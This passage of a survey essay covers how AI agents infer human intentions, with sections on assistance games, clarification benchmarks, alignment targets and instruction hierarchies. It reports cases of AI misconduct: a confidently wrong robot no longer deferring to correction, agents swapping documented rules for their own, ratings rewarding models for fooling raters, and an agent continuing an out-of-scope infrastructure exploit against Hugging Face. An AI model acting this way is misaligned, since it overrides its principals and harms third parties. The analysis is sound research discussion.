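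They call a person "literal" if she just pursues her objective and "pedagogic" if she acts to teach it. In their example, a robot watches a person walk somewhere to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it's allowed. If grass isn't allowed, both take the pavement.

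Suppose the robot starts at 50:50 on whether grass is forbidden and sees her take the pavement. It becomes 2/3 sure that grass is forbidden if it assumes she is literal, and certain if it assumes she is teaching. If it is wrong that she is literal, it learns less than it could have, but if it is wrong that she is teaching, it can become certain of something false because she happened to prefer the pavement that day.

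Milli and Dragan prove that the second mistake is never better than the first, in any game where both players want the same result:

1. A robot that assumes literal behaviour does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person, because a teacher adapts her behaviour to help that robot.
2. With a literal person, that robot does at least as well as one that expects teaching, because it has the right model of her.
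3. So a literal-minded robot with a teacher does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching with a person who isn't teaching.

They then used data from 60 people who moved around a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some participants only had to score well. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that the learner's points would be added to theirs. The robot had to work out which colours were safe.

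As the proof predicts, a robot did worse when it wrongly assumed people were teaching than when it made the opposite mistake. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that the literal model fitted about 30% of these people better than the teaching model did. But in simulations, this lowered the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching by only about ten percentage points, which would still have left it ahead. People must also have departed from the teaching model in ways that nobody identified.

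A model that predicts someone's behaviour better won't necessarily make it easier to infer what they want. Suppose a robot is trying to work out whether someone wants tea or coffee. If she reaches for the tea caddy or the coffee jar, the robot can infer the right drink with any sensible model, but if she reaches for the kettle, she could want either. A model that predicts very well when she will reach for the caddy or the jar, but poorly when she will reach for the kettle, may predict her movements better overall and still be worse for inferring which drink she wants.

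Literal Lisa caused this problem in the building game, where the usual inference from her omissions was mostly wrong. The problem also counts in favour of the way inverse reward design treats Alice. The robot might have taken her silence about lava as a hint that lava was safe if it had assumed that she was choosing her proxy to teach it.

### Aims and errors

The most basic objection to inferring people's aims from their behaviour is that behaviour also depends on how well they pursue those aims, which is unknown too. If a cook always burns the soup, we can't tell from that alone whether she wants good soup and is bad at making it or wants burnt soup and is succeeding.

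*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a person's behaviour alone doesn't determine what she wants. The paper describes a person by a reward and a "planner", the procedure that turns her reward into behaviour. For any reward, some planner would produce exactly the behaviour we observe. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the result holds even if we know what she would do in every situation.

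It seems natural to prefer the simplest explanation, but some very simple ones are absurd:

- She wants nothing at all and just behaves this way.
- Her only aim at each moment is to do whatever she in fact does, and she succeeds perfectly.
- Her only aim at each moment is to avoid whatever she in fact does, and she fails perfectly.

If we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes something, these explanations need little more than a description of her behaviour. A realistic explanation has to include how strongly each of her biases affects her. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that reversing both the reward and the planner of a realistic explanation gives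 another that is about as simple and fits her behaviour just as well, but in which she wants the opposite.

They acknowledge a weakness in the argument. They prove that the absurd explanations are close to the simplest, given a reasonable programming language, but argue only informally that the realistic one is much longer. The reversed explanation is a serious enough problem on its own, and it doesn't depend on the informal argument.

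Asking the cook doesn't solve the problem, because her answer is more behaviour that we have to interpret. If she says she wanted good soup, that is evidence only if we assume that people usually say what they want. The pupil who added two presented a similar problem, because the answers up to 1000 fitted many rules.

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves reply that people judge each other's aims all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. A machine would need some of these too. This seems right, and inverse reward design already makes one such assumption, that Alice tends to choose proxies that produce behaviour she likes. This rules out an Alice who carefully picks the worst. The result shows that a machine can't learn aims from behaviour with no assumptions, but a few weak ones may be enough to exclude the absurd cases.

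### Wrong about the person

But the assumptions may be wrong in their details. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that the relationship between human preferences and behaviour is much more complicated than any commonly used model of it, such as one in which people choose well but with some random error. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) adds that no model of people will ever be completely accurate, so we need to know whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

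Alice's robot could go badly wrong even if its only mistake were thinking that she tested her proxy on the map with the lava. On that map, "avoid grass" sends the robot straight across the lava. If lava were terrible, she would have lost 53 points instead of 8, so the chance that she would have written that proxy is about *e*⁻⁴⁵, or less than one in a billion billion. The robot would therefore become almost certain that lava is harmless.

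It is also now too certain to wait for her correction, unless it thinks she never makes mistakes. I think this is the most serious weakness of relying on uncertainty to keep a machine correctable, because the machine loses its reason to defer when it is confidently wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines this kind of case by giving the robot the wrong reward model from the start. It makes one exception, for a robot hard-coded to shut down when told to. Such a rule works whatever the robot believes, but the designer then has to decide who may give the order, which is the same problem the toddler raised.

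Another reply is to give the robot less extreme beliefs. If it had allowed even a 1% chance that Alice had never seen lava, it would still have thought she might hate lava, since that possibility explains her proxy far better than recklessness does. But someone has to think of that possibility. Someone also has to put a reward that penalises lava on the robot's list, or the robot can't discover that Alice hates it.

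The method also needs starting probabilities, and these matter most where the proxy gives no evidence, which is where the method was supposed to help. In the lava example, a robot that went by the average drove into the lava or around it depending on the probabilities it started with, before it had any information about Alice. Sensible starting probabilities could come from other people's behaviour, or from a language model trained on plenty of text about lava. That should work well for common preferences but less well for unusual ones.

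### Building houses and making breakfast

Researchers had previously solved assistance games only with a handful of possible objectives. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible objectives. In this game, a person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan. The assistant learns to predict what the person will do and what will earn reward, and uses these predictions to search for good moves.

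In tests on houses the assistant hadn't seen before, a simulated person working alone completed 70.8% of the house, using about 200 building actions. With the assistant's help, the pair completed 79.8%, and the simulated person used 158 actions. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method built almost nothing, apparently because it learned early that most guesses lost points. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested their assistant with real players, who needed significantly fewer actions with its help and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When it built a wall too high and the player broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

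Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, instead of the usual training on people's ratings. They argue that ratings reward a model for fooling the rater and give it no reason to stay unsure about what the user wants. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) likewise says that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the agent's performance depends on the person's true reward.

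That is true within the game, but somebody has to calculate the true reward to train the agent. This was easy in Minecraft because each goal came from a collection of finished houses. Nobody has such a collection for what people want from a language model, so a developer would have to estimate the reward, and Goodhart's law would apply to the estimate.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the assistance game to language models without any training. The system, REVOIR, has a language model describe in words several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. It then compares the expected benefit of asking a question with that of acting straight away.

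One test used cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 49.5% of the preferences of users it had no information about. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56%, which suggests how much a better prior can help. A model trained to ask questions in this setting satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

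Another test used ambiguous factual questions. In one version the conversation ended with the system's answer, and in the other the user could correct the answer. With a small Llama model, allowing corrections reduced the total number of questions and corrections REVOIR needed, but increased it for every other method. REVOIR treated corrections as further evidence of what the user meant, as an agent in an assistance game should.

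REVOIR has no access to the true reward either, so a language model estimates how well each possible response would serve each possible intention. Goodhart's law could therefore apply, though probably not much in the factual test, where the system compared only five candidate questions and wrote a single answer. Language models also simulated the users. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, but a simulated user may still be easier to interpret than a person, because the system interpreting it also uses a language model. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues partly guarded against this by giving the assistant a different model of the user from the one in the test, and they say that REVOIR still needs testing with real people.

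## Guessing, investigating or asking

REVOIR chose between acting and asking, but an agent can often investigate before doing either. For example, a servant who doesn't know which cut of meat the family uses can check last week's bill.

He faces this choice whenever an instruction is underspecified, meaning that its words and the available context together don't settle what the agent should do. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes this from ambiguity, which is a property of the language. The same words can therefore be clear in one house and underspecified in another. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells an agent to "handle" a request, and the agent pays some overdue tickets. The user might have wanted it to reject the request, or only to report it.

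### What a question is worth

Suppose a request has two possible readings. Acting on the right one gains the principal 10 points, acting on the wrong one loses her 30, and asking her a question loses her 1. The agent assigns probability *p* to the more likely reading.

- **Guess:** 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 30
- **Ask:** 10 − 1 = 9, if she knows the answer

These are equal when *p* is 39/40, so the agent should ask unless it is more than 97.5% sure. More generally, a question helps only when the guess would have been wrong, and it then turns the loss into a gain. It is worth asking if

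(1 − *p*) × (gain from a right guess + loss from a wrong one) > cost of the question.

| Right guess | Wrong guess | Cost of a question | Ask if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −30 | 1 | 97.5% |
| 10 | −1,000 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 10 | −30 | 10 | 75% |
| 10 | −2 | 1 | 91.7% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 50% (so never) |

Most errands have more than one gap, so asking is not always as clearly worthwhile as it is in the first row. Say the servant is 99% sure about each of Lieber's eight points, and a mistake on any of them ruins the errand. A question about one point gains about 0.4 but loses 1, so none of the eight is worth asking. If he asked them all, he would lose 8 points to gain 3.1 and be a nuisance. But a single question that covered all eight ("The usual, from the usual place?") would also gain 3.1 and lose only 1.

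Questions are also less useful when the principal can easily correct a mistake. If a question loses her 1 point and a correction that fully fixes the mistake loses her 2, asking is better only when the agent is more likely to be wrong than right. That never happens if the agent picks the more likely of two readings. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that REVOIR often reached this conclusion by itself when users could correct its answers. Ordinary reasoning models adapted less well and asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

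*Value of Information* (2026) gives the general rule for deciding whether to ask. For each possible question, the agent works out how well it would do on average after hearing the answer, then subtracts both how well it would do by acting now and a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

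The rule accounts for only the next question, so it can undervalue a question whose answer leads to a more useful one. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) discusses this complication. Asking who is coming to dinner doesn't tell the servant what to buy, but the answer may prompt him to ask whether the guests are fasting. The trouble involved in asking also changes during a task, from little while he is still in the kitchen to a lot once he has reached the market.

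*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a question has no value if no answer to it would change anything. A question that the principal can't answer has no value either. If the agent is 90% sure of its reading and the principal is certain to know the answer, asking gains 4 points and loses 1. If there is only a 20% chance that she knows, asking gains 0.8 points and still loses 1.

The agent may then do better to investigate. Suppose it loses half a point by checking the records, and would otherwise lose a full point by asking a principal who knows the answer. If the records are more likely than not to settle the matter, it should check them first, because it won't have to ask when they do.

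### Whether models ask

People's first requests often leave out information that an agent could ask for. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a program that searches for documents and writes a report from them. When the researchers reworded a question after seeing an answer, the final version added information in 176 of 203 cases. The first version had lacked a limit such as a period or place in 45% of those 176 cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

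Wen and colleagues then removed details of these kinds from the questions in three existing tests. Three research agents wrote reports that met the original needs less well, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before, so checking the references would not reveal the problem. The agents often didn't notice that anything was missing, and when they did, they often carried on without asking.

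Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave four language models planning puzzles in which a person had told a robot only some of her goals and had mistaken beliefs about its situation. The models saw her plan and had to name all her goals. None asked a question unprompted, but this is weak evidence about how they usually behave, because the prompt required a list of goals and nobody was there to answer.

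The results were mixed when the researchers had three of the models write questions and another model, which knew the goals, answer them. Gemma's success rate on block-stacking puzzles rose from 13% to 42%, but Qwen's on rover puzzles fell from 52% to 37%. The share of Qwen's rover answers that included goals the person didn't have rose from 5% to 34%. The model that answered the questions sometimes made false statements, which may partly explain the worse results.

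The decision example assumed that asking settles the matter, but an agent also has to ask the right questions. Dai, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, mathematically models decisions made while part of the situation is hidden, in this case the task the user wants done. A simulated user might want a particular toy excavator but begin with "I need something to keep him busy". The assistant can talk to the user for up to 15 turns before it starts work. After each turn it ranks 15 candidate tasks in a separate conversation, so that it can't use the list to choose its questions.

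When they stopped asking questions, 14 models had ranked the right task first in an average of 22% of shopping cases, 28% of professional work cases and 32% of programming cases. Choosing at random would be right about 7% of the time. GPT-5.4 typically stopped after one or two turns, the Claude and Gemini models after four to six, and Qwen3.5-9B after six to nine. The extra turns didn't help Qwen3.5-9B much. It found the right product 16% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-5.4.

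Fifty people then took the assistant's place for five products, with users whose opening requests were less vague. They found the right product 48% of the time, against 37% for the best model and about 25% for the median one. With so few sessions, the lead over the best model could be chance. A follow-up gives stronger evidence that the people held better conversations. When the models guessed from the people's conversations, their median score rose to 49.5%, so they could draw the right conclusion from a good conversation but had failed to hold one themselves.

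The low scores may exaggerate the problem, though. Dai and colleagues ran the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and counted only one of 15 similar products as correct. A real parent who started with "something to keep him busy" might be happy with several of the toys.

Training with reinforcement learning helped somewhat, raising Qwen3.5-9B's score on the shopping task from 15% to 24% and reducing the share of cases in which it was confidently wrong from 53% to 19%. Prompting may not be enough. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. Their training method therefore uses one reward for asking at the right time and another for questions whose answers make the correct reply more likely.

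For the same reason, the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it judges when to ask. The trained agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions, and judged correctly whether to ask for 84% of all instructions, vague and clear. An agent that always asked would score 100% on the first measure, but it would also question every user whose instructions were clear. *CLEAT* also found that methods which asked equally often could differ a lot in how well they judged when to ask.

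How much the answer to a clarifying question helps depends on what the instruction left out. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification would raise task completion by 15 percentage points when the goal is underspecified, but by only 1 point when a constraint is. The difference makes sense because an agent can finish a task without knowing that it has broken a rule. Compliance with constraints would rise by 4.5 points. These figures are estimates because the agents didn't receive the answers.

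### A user who doesn't know

In Dai's experiment, the simulated user had access to the exact task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, studied users who don't know everything their task requires. In their example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and a user asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The request logs show that the timed-out payments have usually gone through and only the response was lost. If the agent simply adds the module, customers will pay twice.

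Liu and colleagues distinguish three sets of requirements. The stated requirements are what the user asks for, here a retry. The true requirements are everything the finished work has to satisfy, including charging each order exactly once. The inferred requirements are the agent's current estimate of the true ones, based on the instruction and the project.

The TiGanEval test has 40 programming tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five true requirements. The user's first message never covers more than two of the five, and in 39% of the tasks it covers none. The agent can discover the others from the project's code and records, by running experiments, or by asking the user. A language model plays the user and answers using only what such a person would know. It replies to questions beyond that with "I do not know" and a request that the agent find out from the project.

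When the agent submits work that fails, the user describes a problem it has caused, such as an order charged twice, and the agent can try again, up to four times in all. Liu and colleagues compare three conditions:

- **Literal:** the prompt tells the agent to treat the user's requests as the complete specification and to infer nothing beyond them.
- **Partial:** the agent gets the same incomplete instruction, but the prompt says that the user's messages are evidence and may be wrong about causes.
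- **Full:** the prompt is the same as in Partial, but the instruction spells out all five requirements.

The table shows how often five of the eight strongest models met all five requirements.

| Model | Literal, first try | Partial, first try | Partial, within four tries | Full, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
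| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |

On their first try, all eight did 53 to 67 percentage points worse with the partial instruction than with the full one. Treating the instruction as evidence helped them meet 16 to 34 percentage points more of the individual requirements than they did under the Literal prompt. But the Literal prompt forbids agents from fixing problems they notice, so this comparison measures how much inference adds rather than what models do by default.

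After the user complained, models met 45% of the requirements behind the complaints on the next try and another 15% on the one after, but still missed 40%. They could meet most of that 40% when the full instruction stated the rule, so the difficulty was inferring the rule from the complaint. In one task, the user reports a connection that stayed open after a response had ended. The rule is that the program must close the connection whether the response finishes, fails or is abandoned halfway, so an agent that fixes only the reported case will fail again.

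An audit of 100 failed attempts suggests that agents often had the evidence they needed and misused it:

- In 25, the agent replaced a rule that the project documented with one of its own and stuck to it.
- In 21, a test that the agent had run showed the fault, but it never fixed it.
- In 11, it repaired the reported case and missed the rule.
- In 10, it followed the user's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it.
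- In 5, it never ran the test that would have settled the question.

Another 4 broke something that had worked, and the remaining 24 collapsed, for example by making the same call over and over. Small models accounted for most of the collapses.

Liu and colleagues also required agents to investigate and write a plan before editing anything. This didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models tested, partly because the agents often stopped investigating too early. Research tasks were harder than programming tasks, probably because a badly designed study still runs, whereas a faulty program often produces an error.

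The test depends on someone deciding what the true requirements are. A language model drafted them from tasks with complete specifications, and human experts reviewed them. Hardly anyone would dispute that customers should pay only once. But another task, a nightly check of computer settings, requires a new entry in the record when a fault clears and later returns. The reviewers made sure that the evidence in the project pointed to one required behaviour. This makes the scoring consistent, but it doesn't show that a real owner would have minded if the check had reopened the old entry instead.

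Liu and colleagues examined 100 programming sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between users and coding agents. In 56% of the sessions, the first instruction omitted something that later proved necessary. Annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. They considered everything that had happened before the user stated each requirement, including errors in the agent's own work, so the agent could presumably have inferred fewer of them at the start.

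### Unsaid and unknown

A housekeeper who says "some of the eggs" may know that she wants four, in which case the servant can find out by asking. The user with the failing checkout doesn't know about the lost responses, so the agent can't learn from her that the payments went through.

She knows what she wants but is missing a fact. If the agent asked whether customers should pay twice, she would say no, and she arguably meant to exclude double charges all along, as the father meant to exclude dice. But the agent would only think to ask if it already suspected a double charge, and it could then learn more from the logs than from her.

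An agent that mistakes an unknown fact for something the user left unsaid will question someone who can't help. The user may even guess, and a confident wrong answer is worse than "I do not know". The research agents that Wen and colleagues tested made the opposite mistake. When the question lacked a detail that only the user could supply, the agents searched more widely and found more new documents, but they made no greater use of what they found.

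Often the agent needs to investigate first and then ask. It can learn from the logs that most of the timed-out payments succeeded, but not whether the user would rather complete those orders automatically or check them by hand. Only she can decide that, and she needs to know what the agent found to decide sensibly.

She may also have no preference yet, just as the father may not have intended either to allow or to rule out playing dice for matchsticks. Someone who asks for a toy "to keep him busy" may not have thought about trucks or trains, but it can still be useful for the agent to ask which she would like.

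## Whose intention counts, and which one

An agent that asks a customer which toy she would like assumes that her answer should decide the choice. The child it is for might prefer a drum, and the neighbours would prefer something quieter. Even if only the customer's preferences count, she may ask for one toy but usually buy another, and she may regret both choices when she learns more.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things developers could try to make an AI system follow: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. For many requests, following any of the six would lead to the same action, so the differences only show when a request is slightly awkward.

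### One request, six verdicts

Suppose Martin tells his AI assistant, "Cancel my gym membership." The assistant can read his email, so it has information he hasn't mentioned or doesn't know himself.

| What the assistant follows | It does... | So it... |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what he tells it to do | cancels today, and he loses two weeks he has paid for |
| Expressed intentions | what he intends it to do | cancels from the end of the month |
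| Revealed preferences | what his behaviour shows he prefers | does nothing, because he has cancelled three times before and always rejoined within a fortnight |
| Informed preferences | what he would want if he were rational and informed | moves him to an off-peak membership he hasn't heard of, since he is only leaving because of the price |
| Interests | what is objectively best for him | keeps the membership and books the exercise class his doctor recommended, which he hates |
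| Values | what it morally ought to do, by his standards or society's | waits until his wife knows, because she shares the membership and swims there for her bad knee |

Gabriel reports fairly clear agreement among researchers that an agent shouldn't follow instructions extremely literally (the first row). He cites King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold.

Expressed intentions are much better, but an intention can be irrational, misinformed or cruel. If Martin were cancelling to keep his wife out of the pool, an assistant that understood him perfectly would help him do it. He may also have no relevant intention. Gabriel points out that a very fast system would often face situations its principal hadn't thought about and have no time to consult him.

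Behaviour covers more situations, but people often choose what harms them, out of ignorance or addiction. Some of their preferences concern other people's private lives, and some are malicious. Gabriel also quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people who have had little all their lives may more easily accept having little. An assistant that learned from their choices would go on offering them little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says that developers nevertheless rely heavily on preferences, for example by giving users what their clicks suggest they want.

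Relying on a person's informed preferences corrects for mistakes about facts, but the person may still have bad aims. David Hume argued that someone can have all the facts, reason perfectly about means, and still want to hurt himself or somebody else. Some philosophers reply that a rational person must also have worthwhile aims, so nobody could rationally devote his life to counting blades of grass. Gabriel thinks this view can't guide a machine because there is too little agreement about which aims are worthwhile.

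People disagree less about what is good for a person, such as health, shelter and friends. But even if stealing were in Martin's interest, he wouldn't be entitled to steal. A list of his interests also doesn't show how to weigh them against his wife's. The assistant in the table also neglected one of those interests when it booked Martin into a class he hates, because Gabriel includes autonomy among the things that make a life go well.

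The difficulty with values is deciding which ones count and who chooses them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) adds that Gabriel defines values too vaguely to put into practice. It proposes treating them as the criteria people use in making choices, excluding criteria that are only a means to something else. Researchers could then ask people about choices they have made, which makes values easier to study but doesn't determine whose criteria should take priority.

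Gabriel still prefers values, because a principle can combine the other items on the list. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, would let Martin direct his assistant as he likes unless this harmed someone else. Gabriel wants a fair way of choosing principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, and he doesn't think developers need to discover the true moral theory first.

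Developers may choose an item from the list without noticing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) observes that inferring a reward from behaviour amounts to choosing revealed preferences, while methods that try to correct for people's biases arguably target informed preferences.

Some of the disagreement in the table goes away if the assistant tells Martin about the off-peak membership, because his actual and informed preferences on that point will then be the same. Telling him won't settle the disagreement with his doctor, though, or give his wife a say.

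### Trying to do what someone wants

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a definition that avoids much of this. Under it, an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called this "intent alignment".

The definition is about what the AI is trying to do, not whether it succeeds. Suppose an AI believes that its user likes apples and goes to buy some, but he actually prefers oranges. We can describe what it is trying to do in two ways:

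- It is trying to do *whatever he wants*. This is true.
- The thing he wants is oranges, and it is trying to get *those*. This is false.

Philosophers call these the *de dicto* and *de re* readings. Christiano means the *de dicto* reading, so the AI with the apples is aligned but mistaken. An AI that brought oranges only because the greengrocer paid it a commission would not be aligned, even though the user would get what he wanted.

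This separates two faults that are easy to confuse. Bensinger's genie knew what its makers wanted but didn't try to do it, while the AI with the apples tries but doesn't know what the person wants. Better information would help only the AI with the apples. An AI that is trying also has a reason to find out more, and Christiano expects it to decide whether to ask by considering how important the decision is, how confident it is, and how annoying the question would be.

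The definition is less clear about what "wants" means, as Christiano admitted. Martin's assistant could follow his intentions, his habits or his informed preferences, and in each case sincerely be trying to do what he wants. Christiano treats harmful mistakes as a problem of knowledge or ability. This is a reasonable way to divide up the research, but it means an assistant can be "aligned" and still do a lot of damage by mistake.

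What someone wants an agent to do can also differ from what he wants to happen. *What term do people use for the definition of alignment*, a question on an online forum, gives the example of an employer who wants his parents to be well looked after but doesn't intend his employee to look after them. Similarly, Martin presumably wants to live a long time, but he asked his assistant to deal with a membership, not to look after his heart. I think this is the best objection to the exercise class. Even if the class is good for Martin and serves something he wants, arranging it isn't what he wants the assistant to do.

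### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky (2004) argued in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that an agent sometimes has to look past the request. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A because he asked for it wouldn't help him much. A friend who knows where the diamond is could instead hand him box B, tell him to ask for it, let him look inside, or quietly move the diamond into box A. The friend could also let Fred learn to choose more carefully.

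Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. He proposed that a superintelligent machine start from the volition of humankind, meaning what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The machine would act only where these wishes largely agreed, hence the name *coherent extrapolated volition*.

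The imagined wish can be close to the person's actual wish or far from it. Yudkowsky measures this distance by how hard the wish would be to explain:

- **Short:** Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation.
- **Medium:** He would need a long education, after which it would seem obvious.
- **Long:** He would find it incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky puts box B at a short distance. In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts people. In fact, Fred hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky expects Fred would be horrified by his plan if his hatred faded, so he doesn't count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition. He puts this example at medium distance.

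The obvious objection is that a machine that overrules Fred on behalf of an imaginary, wiser Fred is paternalistic, because it is still overruling him. Yudkowsky raised this problem himself. He thought people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". His reasons were that people are too bad at this kind of guessing and too fond of running other people's lives.

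Yudkowsky made an exception for very powerful machines. He saw little moral difference between shooting Fred and giving him a genie that warns him his wish is dangerous, but grants it after he tells it to stop answering back. This is persuasive when the wish would kill the person making it, but it doesn't support a general policy of ignoring what people say, since some choices, such as Martin leaving his gym this month, won't kill anyone.

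Yudkowsky also wanted the machine to be more willing to prevent things than to bring them about. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow, he thought the machine should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have but shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake. This answers the charge of paternalism less well than it seems to, because most paternalism consists of stopping people from doing things, such as drinking wine. His requirement that the forbidden range be narrow is more helpful, since it leaves Fred free to do almost everything else. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, he wanted the machine to call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

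More knowledge can also change what a person cares about. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist who wonders whether a large random pattern in a mathematical game will eventually die out. If years of study would turn the hunter into the computer scientist, he could reasonably ask why the computer scientist's wishes should count as his own. Someone also has to choose what he studies, and a priest and a physicist would choose differently.

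These problems grow as the extrapolation moves further from what the person currently thinks and wants. The housekeeper whose guests were fasting would no longer want the beef once she heard about the fast, and nothing else about her would have to change. An agent can rely on that kind of extrapolation fairly safely, and when it has time it can tell her about the fast.

### Intentions found after the event

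If the housekeeper says at dinner that she never wanted beef on a fast day, she may be right, or she may be improving her memory. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, thinks this is a problem for the whole idea of judging AI systems by what people intended. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can observe an intention directly.
2. The word can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or a result the user would have endorsed.
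3. So after something goes wrong, people can nearly always find an intention that it violated.
4. If the bad result counts as evidence of misalignment, then "misaligned" becomes a name for anything that went wrong, and nobody can test whether it applies.
5. So we should judge a system against a target fixed in advance, just as the law of negligence judges people by what they could have known when they acted.

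In his example, an AI system invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The system's makers are delighted. If the invention later did terrible harm, someone who judged alignment by results would have to say the system had been misaligned all along.

Consider a client, Nora, who chooses a yellow from a colour card for her kitchen. When she sees the finished walls she says, "That isn't what I wanted." She could be right in any of three ways:

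- The painter used a different yellow from the one she chose.
- He used the right one, but it looks green in her kitchen, which gets little sun.
- It looks just as she expected, and she has gone off it.

Nora's words are the same in each case, so Großmann is right that her complaint doesn't show that the painter did anything wrong. If the target was fixed in advance, he is at fault in the first case but not in the third. The second case depends on what the target was. He met it if it was "the yellow on the card", but not if it was "a yellow that looks like the card on these walls". Fixing the target beforehand prevents Nora from changing it later, but somebody still has to choose whether to base it on her instruction or her informed preference.

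A fixed target also doesn't have to be written down. The father who hadn't meant dice said so only after the babysitter had taught his children to gamble, but he was telling the truth. A fair test is whether somebody who knew only what the babysitter knew beforehand could have predicted his complaint. Most people could have, but hardly anyone could have predicted that Nora would stop liking yellow. This test includes unstated intentions but excludes ones that people invent afterwards.

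An AI agent can identify the intention behind its task before the outcome is known, so that nobody has to reconstruct it in hindsight. Großmann's paper quotes an example from METR's investigation of the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" and then decided to continue, because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

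Nora's change of mind still affects what the painter should do next. He doesn't owe her a free second coat, but if she orders a blue one, he shouldn't insist on yellow because she chose it first. Her new order replaces the old one from then on, but it doesn't make the first coat a mistake.

It would be different if the painter had talked her into liking the wrong yellow. She would be satisfied, and a record of her satisfaction would count in his favor. Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for the general problem that an AI system can change the preferences by which people later judge it. This is a strong reason to record the target early, and a reason not to treat a customer's satisfaction as proof that the agent did what she asked.

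### When the business and the customer disagree

Companies that develop language models have to tell them which instructions to follow, and whose. OpenAI (2025) does this in its Model Spec, a long description of how it wants its models to behave. In the version of October 2025, every instruction has one of five levels of authority, from highest to lowest:

1. **Root:** OpenAI's fixed rules, which nobody else can override.
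2. **System:** rules that OpenAI can vary, for example with the user's age.
3. **Developer:** instructions from the business that builds a product on the model.
4. **User:** instructions from the person using the product.
5. **Guideline:** defaults that the context alone can override. Someone who asks for a realistic pirate has overridden the default against swearing without mentioning it.

Quoted text and web pages have no authority of their own, so a model shouldn't obey an order it happens to read on a website.

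The model first collects all the instructions that might apply. It then drops any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, that a later instruction at the same level has replaced, or that seem to be mistakes. An instruction conflicts with a higher-level one if it violates either the wording or the implied intent of that higher-level instruction. So a user can't get around a business's rule with a request that fits the rule's wording but defeats its purpose.

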